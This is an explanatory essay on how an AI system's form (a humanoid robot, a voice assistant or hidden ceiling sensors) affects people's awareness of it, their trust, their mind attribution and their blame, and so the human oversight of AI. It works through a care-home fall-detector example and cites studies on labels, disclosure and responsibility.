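# How the form of an AI system affects human oversight

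## Three forms of AI and the steps of oversight

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means monitoring a running AI system, detecting its errors and intervening when it goes wrong. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act calls for human oversight of high-risk systems, but people were supervising automation in aviation and nuclear power decades before the Act. The systems they supervise have since become more varied. A system's form is the way it is presented to people. The same AI can take the form of a robot with a body, a voice or chat partner, or software inside a building or workflow that few people think of as AI.

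A common worry is that AI with no visible presence escapes oversight because people check what they can see. That is plausible, but poor oversight may also have causes unrelated to a system's appearance. People have little reason to check reliable systems, overworked staff check less whatever the system looks like, and some organisations never audit their systems properly.

Suppose a care home buys an AI model that uses a depth camera to detect whether a resident has fallen. The supplier offers the model in three forms. The first is a humanoid robot with the camera in its head, which patrols the corridor at night and fetches a care worker if it detects a fall. The second is a bedside voice assistant with the camera built in, which asks the resident if they are all right and then speaks to the night desk. The third is a set of ceiling sensors, and staff see only its alerts on the pagers they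 already carry. All three can miss a fall or raise a false alarm over a dropped duvet.

These builds follow a classification from Glikson and Woolley's *Human Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a review of two decades of experiments from several disciplines. They sorted AI into robotic, virtual and embedded forms, and identified form, together with the system's capabilities, as an important influence on whether people trust it. Virtual AI includes characters on a screen, but the most relevant kind here is conversational AI, which people meet as a distinct partner in text or speech. Embedded AI has no visible identity of its own. It is also called ambient AI when it senses or acts on a physical setting, as the ceiling sensors do. Glikson and Woolley noted that few studies cover more than one form, so findings about robots usually come from experiments that tested only robots.

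### Body, likeness, visibility, autonomy

Discussions of an AI system's form tend to conflate four properties that a designer can set separately. One is having a body. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a paper on robots that adapt to their users, ties physical embodiment to being present in the user's surroundings and able to act there through a material body. A smart speaker has a casing but cannot act with it, so it belongs with conversational AI. A robot's body need not look human, and its task may not require a body. Deng, Mutlu and Matarić, in *Embodiment in Socially Interactive Robots*, point out that most social robots could do their tasks without touching anything. For example, a robot can detect a fall with its camera, without using its arms.

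Human likeness is separate from having a body. A face on a tablet and a robot on a wheeled cart each have only one of the two. The word "anthropomorphism" refers both to human-like design and to people's habit of attributing human traits to machines, which they can do even when a machine isn't designed to seem human.

A person can see a device without knowing that it uses AI. A resident may look at the white dome on the ceiling every night and take it for a smoke alarm. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), warns that people may not always know that an automated system is making decisions about them. The home could fix this with a notice on the door, without giving the sensors a face or a body.

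*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes autonomy as how independently a system can perform its functions without human intervention. A system's appearance is a poor guide to its autonomy. The humanoid might only ask whether to call someone, while the ceiling sensors might call an ambulance on their own.

*The benefit of being physically present* (Li, 2015) surveyed 33 experiments and found that robots were more persuasive and better liked when they were in the room than when people saw them on a screen. When a robot and a virtual character both appeared on a screen, people responded to them in much the same way. Li concluded that people react to a robot's presence in the room rather than to its having a body.

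Evidence from ten years later is less clear. *Virtually the Same or Realistically Different?* (Esterwood, Guan and colleagues, 2025) is a meta-analysis of 34 studies that compared robots in the room with robots on a screen or in virtual reality. It found no significant difference in how human-like the robots seemed, how strongly people felt them to be social actors, or how engaged people were. Only ten to twelve studies supplied usable numbers for each outcome, with around 40 to 60 participants each on average, and their results varied a lot. The analysis could therefore have missed a real difference, perhaps one that depends on the task or the robot's design. Li's review covered persuasion and task performance, while Esterwood and colleagues pooled mostly questionnaire answers. They cite an earlier meta-analysis in which a physical body improved objectively measured outcomes but left self-reports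 unchanged. Behavioural results matter more here because oversight is something people do. However, both reviews compared physical robots only with something on a display. Neither included a system like the ceiling sensors, and neither shows whether people corrected a machine's mistakes.

### When the difference is not the form

A survey might find that care workers trust ceiling sensors more than humanoid robots. If the robots missed one fall in five and the sensors one in fifty, this difference in trust may reflect performance rather than form. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) draws on a 2021 meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues, covering 69 studies and 7,769 people, in which the robot's performance was the strongest predictor of trust. A person's general readiness to trust also had a modest correlation of 0.22. All of this evidence comes from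 robots, but performance probably affects trust in ceiling sensors too.

A difference in task can also be mistaken for an effect of form. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026), a review of the psychology, reports that people quickly lose trust in an algorithm that gets something wrong, especially on a task they think is easy. A patrolling robot has to get through doorways, and everyone can see when it hits the frame. The sensors don't have to do this, so it is unclear whether the lost trust is an effect of form. That hardly matters to a manager choosing between products, since the doorway problem comes with the robot. But it matters a great deal to anyone who claims that *invisibility* weakens oversight, because the robot and the sensors differ in what they have to do as well as in who can see them.

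Risk also affects whether an attitude turns into behaviour at all, as Everett and colleagues note. Staff may be happy to leave a robot to run the afternoon quiz but still double-check a pager alert about a fall at night. A comparison of those two systems would mostly measure the difference in risk between the tasks.

Results from a single form of AI can mislead in a related way. *Responsible Personalisation* cites an experiment by Van Maris and colleagues in which people tended to trust a robot more in later sessions than in earlier ones. This increase could be specific to robots, or it could happen as people get used to any machine. Distinguishing between these explanations requires a comparison group that uses another form of AI.

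Some experiments compare forms directly. *Behavioural Responses to Robot Conversational Failures* (Kontogiorgos, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) studied how people reacted when a human-like robot or a smart speaker failed in conversation. Reactions to the robot showed more in where people looked, and reactions to the speaker showed more in what they said. Another study by the same first author, summarised in *Responsible Personalisation*, found people more willing to keep using a robot than a speaker after failures. A robot with a face differs from a speaker in several ways at once, so the results cannot be attributed to any one of them. It is also unclear whether willingness to keep using a machine that has just failed reflects patience or poor oversight.

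A controlled test in the care home would use the same model in all three forms, have each miss the same falls at the same hours, and assign staff to them at random. Even this test would not control for every difference, since a robot on patrol can only be in one room at a time.

### Who oversees, and what it takes

Definitions of oversight differ in their details. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes it as supervision of a system by at least one natural person, usually someone with authority to influence the system's actions or their effects. The EDPS asks that people actively monitor the system, evaluate its decisions and be able to intervene. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on oversight while the system is running, when people watch for failures, unsafe behaviour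 or biased outcomes, then overwrite a decision, change an input or pass the problem to someone else.

Detection comes between watching and intervening. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats it as a signal detection problem, in which the care worker has to tell wrong alerts from right ones on incomplete evidence. If she sets her threshold for suspicion low, she will waste time questioning right alerts, and if she sets it high, she will let wrong ones through. Better evidence, such as a short clip of the supposed fall, reduces both kinds of error.

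Researchers disagree about who counts as an overseer. Faas and colleagues expect the role to go to domain experts or to people trained specifically to spot AI failures. Gaube and colleagues go further and define oversight as deliberate, so somebody must assign the role and train the person who fills it. On that view, a resident who notices that the voice assistant keeps mishearing her is not an overseer. The broader usage, which includes ordinary users, suits private homes and streets better, because often nobody there has been assigned the role.

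Some oversight happens away from the bedside. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, which looks for patterns over time, and compliance oversight, which enforces rules and contracts. In the care home, the night worker who cancels a false alarm is doing real-time oversight. The supplier's engineer who sees that misses have increased since the home changed its bed frames is doing systemic oversight, and a compliance officer can order retraining based on residents' complaints. Checks by regulators, auditors, councils or employers are institutional oversight, which can work even when the person at the bedside doesn't know that there is an AI in the room.

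Sterz and colleagues hold that an overseer is effective only if she meets four conditions. She needs causal power, meaning she can take an action that would make a difference. A stop button that does not work gives her only what they call a pseudo-option. She also needs epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the situation to see the risk and what would reduce it. The third condition is self-control, the ability to choose that action and carry it through, which a long, uneventful shift can weaken. Finally, she needs fitting intentions, meaning she wants to reduce the risk.

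### Trust is not reliance

Much of the evidence on the form of AI systems consists of trust scores, which don't directly measure whether people correct a system's errors. Trustworthiness is whether the system deserves trust. Trust is a person's willingness to be vulnerable to the system, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. Reliance is what the person does with the system's output, regardless of what they say about it.

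Everett and colleagues show that people's stated trust in an AI system can differ from their reliance on it. Some people report trusting a system but never use it, perhaps because the technology makes them anxious or the risk seems high. Others say they distrust it but follow it anyway. In one cross-cultural study they describe, participants said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, yet shifted their own judgements about equally after advice from either. Some philosophers object that trusting a machine is a conceptual mistake, since a machine has no goodwill to betray. Everett and colleagues reply that people still treat AI systems as things one can trust, and people's actual conduct is what matters for oversight.

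Calibration is the match between trust or reliance and how dependable the system is. A care worker who expects the fall detector to catch nearly all falls is well calibrated if it catches 98 in 100, but trusts it too much if it catches 80. Her reliance can also be poorly calibrated, for example if she rates the detector as mediocre on a form but still skips her two o'clock round because the pager has been quiet.

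### A chain with four links

For a person to correct an AI's error, several things have to happen in order, and each can be given a probability:

P(error corrected) = P(aware an AI is at work) × P(checks, if aware) × P(recognises the error, if checking) × P(acts, if it is recognised)

Each probability after the first is conditional on the earlier steps, so multiplying them does not require the steps to be independent. The calculation leaves out lucky discoveries, such as a care worker finding a resident on the floor during an ordinary round. She has helped the resident but has not corrected the AI, which will miss the next fall of the same kind.

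Here is the chain for two of the care-home builds. The numbers are invented.

| Step | Humanoid robot | Ceiling sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Aware an AI is at work | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Checks, if aware | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Recognises the error, if checking | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Acts, if it is recognised | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Error corrected | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Staff correct 24 errors in 100 with either build. Everyone notices the robot, but half of those who find an error leave it uncorrected, perhaps because they doubt they are allowed to overrule the robot. With the sensors, half of the staff do not know there is anything to check, but everyone who finds an error corrects it. A notice on the door and a short briefing could make all staff aware of the sensors and double corrections to 48 in 100, provided the newly informed staff check as often as the others. A notice would not help with the robot, which needs a clear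 rule that any care worker may overrule it. That rule would also double corrections to 48 in 100, but it would not help with the sensors, since staff already correct every error they find there.

Two systems with the same correction rate can cause different amounts of harm if one makes more errors. If the robot makes 100 errors a year and the sensors make 20, then 76 of the robot's errors go uncorrected, compared with about 15 of the sensors'. Reliability can also affect oversight itself, because people tend to check a system less when they rarely see it fail.

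The four conditions from Sterz and colleagues fit the chain fairly well. Epistemic access affects awareness and recognition, self-control and fitting intentions affect whether anyone checks and follows through, and causal power affects the last step. Because the links multiply, oversight fails if any of them is zero. In 2020 the English exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group whose members knew about the algorithm. But as the EDPS recounts, the group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied, so the last link was zero however closely the members examined it.

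## Whether people know an AI is there

To oversee an AI, people must first know that it is there. They usually do when it is a humanoid robot or a voice that answers questions, but they may be completely unaware of embedded AI. For example, a care worker may assume that a pressure mat triggers the alerts on her pager, when they come from an AI fall detector. A rule that staff should question the fall detector won't help her, because she doesn't know the building has one.

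### Computing meant to disappear

Some engineers wanted computers to go unnoticed. *The Computer for the 21st Century* (Weiser, 1991) described work at the PARC laboratory in California towards rooms with hundreds of small networked computers that would "vanish into the background". Weiser compared these computers to writing, because people take in a street sign without consciously reading it, and to the electric motors in a car. A typical car of the time had 22 motors, and a driver who paid attention might work out when each one was running but would gain nothing by it.

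Weiser attributed the disappearance of technology to psychology, because people stop noticing what they have learned well. This does little harm to oversight, since a driver who no longer notices the wiper motor still knows that the car has one. People who never knew the technology was there are in a worse position to oversee it. Sal, the office worker in Weiser's imagined future, knows about the light by the door that blinks when there is fresh coffee because she programmed it, but a resident with a sensor above her bed may never have heard of it.

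Weiser did warn that a single rogue device could record everything that happened in a room. As remedies, he proposed encryption and a principle from Jim Morris of Carnegie Mellon University that computers should be about as secure as a locked door, which a burglar can get through but not without leaving traces. These remedies defend against intruders but would not reveal that a properly installed sensor had missed a fall.

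People may discover an unnoticed AI system when it stops working altogether. *Steps Toward an Ecology of Infrastructure* (Star and Ruhleder, 1996), a study of a software system built for a scattered community of biologists, lists becoming visible upon breakdown among the typical features of infrastructure. People notice the server when it is down, for example, or the bridge when it has washed out. Similarly, if every pager in the home went dead, staff would soon ask where the alerts had been coming from. But when the system misses a fall, it looks to staff as if it is working normally, because they get no alert on a quiet night either.

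Star and Ruhleder also argued that infrastructure is relative to the person dealing with it. The water supply is background to a cook, but it is what a plumber works on. *Now You See It* (2021), a critique of the idea that breakdowns reveal hidden infrastructure, stresses that people keep technology working through constant maintenance and repair. The supplier's engineer was always aware of the ceiling sensors, but she is unlikely to be in the building at two in the morning.

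### The filter in the Facebook feed

People can use an algorithm every day without knowing that it exists. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, studied 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois. They asked each person to imagine that a friend had shared a public story and to say whether it would appear in their own News Feed. Twenty-five of the 40 (62.5%) did not know that Facebook left any stories out.

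The researchers then revealed the filtering with FeedVis, an application they had built. It showed everything a person's friends had posted over a period of up to a week beside the posts Facebook had shown. Another view sorted friends by how often their posts appeared. Participants could then rearrange the results as they preferred, and on average moved 43% of their friends to a different category but only 17% of the stories. Many were surprised or angry at first, though 21 of the 40 came to appreciate the filter during the study.

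Before the session, the unaware users had found their own explanations for the missing posts. Some thought they had scrolled too quickly. Seven assumed that certain friends didn't post, and others concluded that a friend didn't feel close enough to share things with them. These mistakes matter for oversight because a person who already has an explanation for an error has little reason to look for another. A night worker who has never heard of the fall detector may blame a missed fall on the colleague who did the last round.

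Aware users were more active on Facebook. They opened it about 27 times a day on average, against seven for unaware users. All seven people who managed a Facebook page or group were aware, and they could see how many people each post had reached. Long exposure to the feed did not seem to make people aware, since the two groups did not differ noticeably in how long they had been members, how many friends they had or how much of their friends' content Facebook showed them. Cause and effect could run either way, because someone who knows about a filter has more reason to adjust it. But if activity leads to awareness, people are less likely to notice ambient systems, which often give them nothing to adjust.

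Two to six months later, Eslami and colleagues emailed the participants, and 30 replied. Of these, 21 said they had started trying to influence what they saw, for example by sorting posts by date or being choosier about what they "liked". Three had cut down on Facebook, and one had stopped using it because she felt lied to. Satisfaction with the feed had stayed the same or risen for 24 of the 30. These are self-reports from a study without a control group. The participants had also attended a laboratory session of one to three hours, which explained far more than any label does.

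The study is also eleven years old, and feed algorithms have been widely publicized since, so the 62.5% is a poor guide to what Facebook users know today. Newer evidence that people can be unaware of AI comes from research on AI-written text. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Long et al., 2025) reports an experiment with 1,500 people on AI-generated public health messages. When the messages were of professional quality and nobody disclosed their origin, audiences did not suspect AI.

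### Lights and labels

The usual remedy is a signal, such as a light, a label or a notice on the door. Portnoff, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Somebody’s Watching Me?*, tested one of the most familiar, the small light beside a laptop's webcam. They told 98 participants that the study was about how people perform tasks on a computer. Each spent 10 to 15 minutes reading, writing an essay, playing a game or watching a video. At a random point the webcam recorded for ten seconds with its blue light on. It did so again while they filled in a paper test in front of the laptop.

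The researchers then asked whether anything unexpected had happened. For the computer task, 28% mentioned the light or the webcam, and for the paper test nobody did. When the question included a list of possible events, the figures rose to 45% and 5%. The webcam footage supports the 45% figure, since 49% of the participants who let the researchers use their footage had looked at the camera during the task.

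A follow-up experiment with 81 people tried a much more conspicuous signal. One group had only the standard light. The other also saw a red, translucent camera symbol that filled the screen, blinked three times and then shrank into a corner, where it went on blinking. These are the shares who picked each event from the list:

| | Standard light (37 people) | Light and camera symbol (44 people) |
|---|---|---|
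| Noticed the indicator, computer task | 41% | 93% |
| Noticed the indicator, paper task | 5% | 59% |
| Reported that the webcam was recording, computer task | 38% | 25% |
| Reported that the webcam was recording, paper task | 5% | 18% |

Far more people noticed the symbol, but there is no good evidence that more of them realised the webcam was recording. The differences in the last two rows are not statistically significant and point in opposite directions. Some participants remembered only red arrows or shapes. Portnoff and colleagues found a similar problem in an online survey of 492 webcam owners. Nineteen had seen the light come on when they weren't using the camera, and 18 of them thought this was normal or the result of human error.

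The people in the webcam study sat right in front of the light, but they were in a university laboratory, where they had little reason to watch for spies, and a webcam is not an AI system. Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses put a similar light on a stranger's face, a small LED that comes on when the camera is recording. *Wearable AR in Everyday Contexts* (2025), an analysis of YouTube videos about wearable devices, reports that users found the LED hard to notice by day and easier to see at night. A Tom's Guide reporter who tested the glasses found it bright enough to notice even in daylight (*This is the blink-and-you'll-miss-it sign that Meta glasses are recording*).

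Both sources suggest that people may not understand the light even when they can see it. The Tom's Guide reporter pointed out that people who don't own the glasses won't know what to look for. In the YouTube videos, many bystanders did not know what the light was for because it lacked the blinking red that people associate with recording. One wearer saw this as an advantage, because a fiancée who disliked being photographed with a phone did not notice the glasses.

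Missing the LED on smart glasses can have serious consequences. Researchers at the University of Sydney (2026) are analysing hundreds of videos that men recorded with smart glasses while approaching women for their contact details, then posted on social media. The glasses often look like ordinary eyewear, and according to a comment from the University of Oxford (2026), noticing the LED is the only hope for the people being filmed.

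In July 2026, Meta announced an update that shuts off the camera on its second-generation glasses if someone has tampered with or destroyed the LED (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The glasses already disabled the camera when a wearer covered the light. The update makes the signal more dependable but no easier to recognise. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of wearers and bystanders in China, asked both groups whether the LEDs were adequate. Several of its other questions, such as whether bystanders would avoid entering the frame, assume they have already noticed the light, so the answers don't show how many passers-by would spot it. New York's courts banned recording-capable eyewear in all courthouses from July 20, 2026, according to *2026 Smart Glasses Market Report and Adoption Statistics* (2026), a measure that doesn't depend on bystanders noticing the light.

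A signal can also be wrong. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) measured people's responses to human and AI-generated faces that they could not reliably tell apart. When a label contradicted a face's real source, people's responses matched the label better than the source. An early brain response was larger when a face had either label than when it had none. A scheme that labels only AI gives no such cue for unlabelled items. If the care home put notices on three of its four monitored rooms, staff might well conclude that the fourth had no sensors.

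### What disclosure costs

An organisation that tells people about its AI may lose some of their trust. In 2025 Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann reported 13 experiments, with more than 5,000 participants, in which people who disclosed that they had used AI were trusted less. The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* reports drops in trust of 16%, 18% and 20% in different situations. Trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, according to *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a paper on crediting AI-generated content in social media.

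Schilke and Reimann (2026), in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, studied why disclosing AI use lowers trust. They give the example of a personnel manager who tells colleagues she used ChatGPT to shortlist job candidates. The colleagues may feel that she departed from normal practice, put in less effort and didn't use her own judgement. In a vignette experiment and a replication, disclosure made people rate someone's work as less typical, committed and authentic, which reduced their trust.

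In these experiments, people lost trust in the person who used the AI, which is different from losing trust in the AI itself. The experiments also involved work that people expect a human to do. Families may not think less of a care home for installing sensors that monitor residents when no staff could, so it is uncertain how much trust an organization would lose by using ambient AI.

Not disclosing the use of AI is also risky. In a summary for the University of Arizona, Schilke and Reimann say their findings suggest that trust falls even more when someone else exposes the use of AI than when the person who used it discloses it. Long et al. found that telling people at the start that AI had generated a health message made the message less credible, and they retained 17% less of the information, but the institution kept its credibility. When people learned about the AI only afterwards, they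 judged the source much less trustworthy.

This gives organisations a reason to hide embedded systems in particular. Suppose that trust in an organisation falls by D if it discloses a system, and by a larger amount E if it stays silent and is exposed. If the chance of exposure is p, silence lowers trust by p × E on average, so an organisation that cares only about its reputation will keep quiet whenever p is less than D/E. With invented figures of 18 points for disclosure and 30 for exposure, it will keep quiet whenever the chance of exposure is below 60%. A care home can hardly hide a humanoid robot from its residents, so p is close to 1, but for ceiling sensors p may be very low. Organisations are therefore least likely to disclose voluntarily where people most need them to, which is one argument for legal duties to disclose.

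### Checking or avoiding

*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) found that disclosing AI use can lead news readers to check sources more without lowering their trust. Participants saw no disclosure, a single line or a detailed account. Both kinds of disclosure led to more source-checking. The detailed account also lowered trust and subscriptions, but with the single line both stayed about the same as with no disclosure. Interviews suggested that people checked sources out of curiosity and interest, while their decision to subscribe depended on trust. This is one study of news readers, and readers who look up a source may still miss a mistake in the article.

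Other experiments found signs that people disengage. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, showed a news article about a proposed policy to a nationally representative sample of 3,861 people. An AI label made the article seem less accurate and reduced interest in the policy, but did not change support for it. Readers who have lost interest are unlikely to check anything, and the lower retention that Long et al. measured also suggests that people paid less attention. Schilke and Reimann expect both reactions. Drawing on earlier research into organisations, they write that when trust falls, people rely more on costly monitoring but also share less information and give less weight to others' guidance.

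The options people have once they know an AI is there probably matter as well. Most of the Facebook users who answered the follow-up had changed how they handled their feed, and few had left. They could change settings and "like" posts, whereas a reader who sees a label on a news article can do little except look up the sources or stop reading. A resident who distrusts the sensor above her bed can ask the night staff to check on her more often, but she can switch the sensor off only if the home has given her a way to do so.

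## How form affects the mind and the blame people ascribe to a machine

Two care workers can both know about the fall detector and still think of it differently. One treats it like a smoke alarm, while the other says that it "keeps an eye on" the residents and that last night it "decided" not to call her. Such talk can be a sign of mind attribution, which means ascribing to a machine the capacity to intend, plan, feel or be responsible. It may be harmless, but a worker who thinks the detector is answerable for a missed fall may feel less answerable herself and check less. Form weakens oversight in this way only if a body or a voice makes people see more of a mind in the machine, and if seeing one makes them feel less responsible.

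### Agency and experience

In *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) tested whether things simply seem to have more or less of a mind, as researchers had assumed. In 2,399 completed online surveys, respondents compared pairs drawn from 13 characters, including a baby, a frog, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. Each survey covered one question, such as whether a five-year-old girl is more able to feel pain than a chimpanzee.

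The ratings of 18 mental capacities fell along two dimensions. Experience covers capacities such as hunger, fear, pain and consciousness, while agency covers self-control, planning, memory and communication. Respondents gave God a lot of agency and little experience. They gave the robot Kismet little experience and some agency, but far less agency than they gave an adult.

When respondents chose which of two characters deserved more punishment for causing a death, their answers correlated strongly with agency (0.82) and weakly with experience (0.22). Reluctance to harm a character correlated weakly with agency (0.26) and strongly with experience (0.85). So if a machine's form affects how much people blame it, it probably does so by changing how much agency they see in it. But only one of the 13 characters was a machine, so the survey can't show how people distinguish between machines.

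*On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) proposes that people are more likely to anthropomorphise when knowledge about humans comes easily to mind and seems to fit, when they want to understand and predict what is around them, and when they lack company. A machine's form matters most for whether knowledge about humans seems to fit it. Eyes or a voice can be enough to trigger the idea of a person, according to Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me*, an article on Epley's research, and *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference* (2026) adds gestures and a human-like shape. The wish to predict things and the wish for company depend less on appearance. Sensors that raise the alarm at odd hours give staff a reason to wonder what the system is trying to do, and a lonely resident might well start talking to the white dome on the ceiling.

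People also differ in how readily they anthropomorphise. Waytz, Cacioppo and Epley (2010) found in *Who Sees Human?* that these differences are stable and predict how much responsibility and trust a person places in an agent. Two homes with the same robot could therefore get different results because their staff differ.

In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and his colleagues claimed that people automatically apply social rules to computers even when they know computers have no feelings. In a 1994 experiment, students worked with a computer tutor that praised its own teaching, and then the students rated the tutor. Those who entered their ratings on the same computer gave it an average of 5.6 out of 10, while those who used an identical computer in another room gave it 4.5. The first group seemed to be sparing the tutor's feelings. *Talking body* (2024) summarises related experiments, which found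 that people preferred computers that flattered them and thought better of a computer when it was labelled a "teammate".

The politeness experiment had only ten students in each group, and its result did not replicate. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated it with 132 participants, and both groups rated the computer 5.7. (CASA stands for "computers are social actors".) Heyselaar suspects that the original effect depended on novelty, because few people in the early 1990s had met a computer that behaved socially. Participants in 2022 may also have assumed that two networked computers share what people type, and so been polite to both. If novelty is the explanation, people may come to treat robots and chatbots less socially too, and experiments in which people meet a robot only once will overstate the effect.

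### Robots, chatbots and ceiling sensors

The broadest evidence comes from *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 162 studies in which participants dealt with either a human or an artificial partner that did the same job equally well. People ascribed less agency (g = −0.705) and less responsibility (g = −0.511) to the artificial partners than to the human ones. Here g is the difference between the two averages in standard deviations, and both differences are fairly large.

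The analysis partly separates the forms. Zhou and colleagues coded whether an agent was physical or virtual, and also whether it had any visible presence, which a robot and an on-screen character both have and a plain chatbot lacks. Neither distinction clearly changed the gap in agency or responsibility, though with 11 studies of agency and 12 of responsibility, the analysis could easily have missed a difference. The circumstances of the encounter mattered more:

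| Ascribed quality | Type of study | Gap between machine and human (g) | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Physical agent | −0.67 | 13 |
| Competence | Virtual agent | −0.23 | 10 |
| Agency | Face to face | −1.25 | 4 |
| Agency | Through a computer | −0.37 (not significant) | 7 |
| Responsibility | Imagined encounter | −0.63 | 9 |
| Responsibility | Real-time encounter | −0.19 (not significant) | 3 |

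The gaps between humans and machines are larger for physical agents and for face-to-face meetings, although they should be smaller if bodies made machines seem more like minds. One possible reason is that the human comparison changes too, since a robot across the table is compared with a living person across the table, while a chatbot is compared with somebody's typed messages. In line with this, the gap in competence was no longer significant when the two partners looked alike. These figures therefore can't show that people see less of a mind in a robot than in a chatbot.

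All the participants knew they had a partner, so none of the studies covers a case like the ceiling sensors. Zhou and colleagues searched the literature in February 2024 and found no study of generative AI that met their criteria.

*Interactions with Pseudo Sapiens*, a thesis from Lund University, compared artificial agents using videos of robots, chatbots and voice assistants. Users ascribed a broadly similar mind to all of them, whatever their bodies or behaviour, and a different one to humans and other living things. This is consistent with the study by Zhou and colleagues, who found no clear effect of form.

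Fluent language seems to be enough to make people wonder whether a machine has a mind. In July 2023 Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked 300 US adults whether ChatGPT was capable of conscious experience, and 67% gave it at least some chance. Heavier users thought it more likely, according to Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'*, which also warns that lay people don't understand consciousness the way a neuroscientist would. The University of Waterloo's 2024 announcement of the survey connects the result with blame, because planning, acting intentionally and self-control are central to how ethics and law assign responsibility.

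The same question produced lower figures a year later, when Colombatto, Birch and Fleming surveyed 410 US adults in the summer of 2024 for *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (2025). Of these, 57% saw some possibility that ChatGPT was conscious. The average rating was 21.5 on a scale from 1 to 100, down from 25.6, and the researchers think the drop may reflect a different sample. The median was only 6, so half of the respondents gave ChatGPT almost no chance of being conscious, even though most did not rule it out.

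Respondents rated ChatGPT much higher for intelligence than for feelings, giving it an average of 59 for capacities such as memory, planning and reasoning, and 12 for capacities such as happiness and fear. Participants also guessed which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, saw advice that supposedly came from ChatGPT, and could then change their answer. They switched 58% of the time when the advice contradicted them. Those who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent switched more often, while those who ascribed more feelings to it switched slightly less often. Accuracy barely changed, from 62.7% to 63.1%, because the researchers had taken the advice from earlier human participants. These are correlations, but they suggest that an overseer who considers a chatbot intelligent is a bigger concern than one who thinks it has feelings.

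*AI models as consciousness attributors* (2026) describes an earlier survey in which self-reflection and emotional expression did more than apparent knowledge to make a language model seem conscious, although respondents could react to the same cue in opposite ways. People with technical expertise can form this impression too. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* (2026) recounts that in 2022 a Google engineer claimed the company's conversational system LaMDA was sentient. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, call the effect "linguistic pareidolia", by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. They also note that ordinary grammar encourages it, since the verb in "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" presents a program as a speaker.

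On this evidence, the bedside voice assistant could easily seem to have as much of a mind as the humanoid robot, even though it has no body. But the surveys covered only chatbots, and none of the respondents had the job of catching a chatbot's mistakes.

### Blaming the machine

A machine's appearance alone can change how people blame it. In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (2016), Bertram Malle, Matthias Scheutz and colleagues gave people a dilemma in which doing nothing lets four people die, while acting sacrifices one person to save them. Participants blamed a human more for acting than for doing nothing, but they blamed a mechanical-looking robot more for doing nothing. This reversal disappeared when they saw a picture of a humanoid robot instead.

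The researchers changed only the picture, so this is better evidence about form than most. Its implications for oversight are less clear, because appearance affected *which* choice attracted more blame, and participants read about a fictional robot rather than supervising one.

People will judge a machine morally even if it has no obvious body. In *AI in the Sky*, Malle, Magar and Scheutz (2019) described a missile strike that might kill a child, with either an AI, an autonomous drone or a human pilot deciding whether to launch it. About 72% of respondents were comfortable making moral judgements about the AI, compared with 51% for the drone. The names may explain some of the difference, since "drone" suggests a vehicle and "AI" suggests something that makes decisions.

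In *The mind in the machine*, Waytz, Heafner and Epley (2014) put people in a driving simulator. Some drove an ordinary car, others had a car that controlled its own steering and speed, and a third group had the same self-driving car with a name, Iris, and a female voice. The researchers then staged a crash that was another driver's fault. People blamed the nameless self-driving car more than the ordinary one, as expected from the link between agency and punishment in the 2007 survey, but they blamed Iris less than the nameless car.

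So a machine can attract blame by acting on its own, and a pleasant voice can reduce that blame. Participants also trusted Iris more, although, as Colombatto and colleagues point out, features like these have nothing to do with how well a car drives. Blaming Iris less was reasonable here because the crash wasn't the car's fault. An overseer would need to be less forgiving when Iris was at fault, but the experiment didn't include such a crash.

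### Blaming the nearest person

People often blame a human instead of the machine. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compared the operators of automated systems to a car's crumple zone, the part that crumples in a collision to protect the people inside. An operator who takes the blame for a system she barely controlled protects the technology and its makers.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where a relief valve stuck open. An indicator light went out when the system sent the signal to close the valve, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. Early accounts put much of the blame on the operators, who had acted on what their panel showed.

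Experiments suggest that outsiders blame a machine less when a human has also made a mistake. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked people about fatal accidents in cars that a human and a machine controlled together. When only one made an error, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both did, they blamed the machine less. An overseer who misses a machine's error is in the same position, because both have failed.

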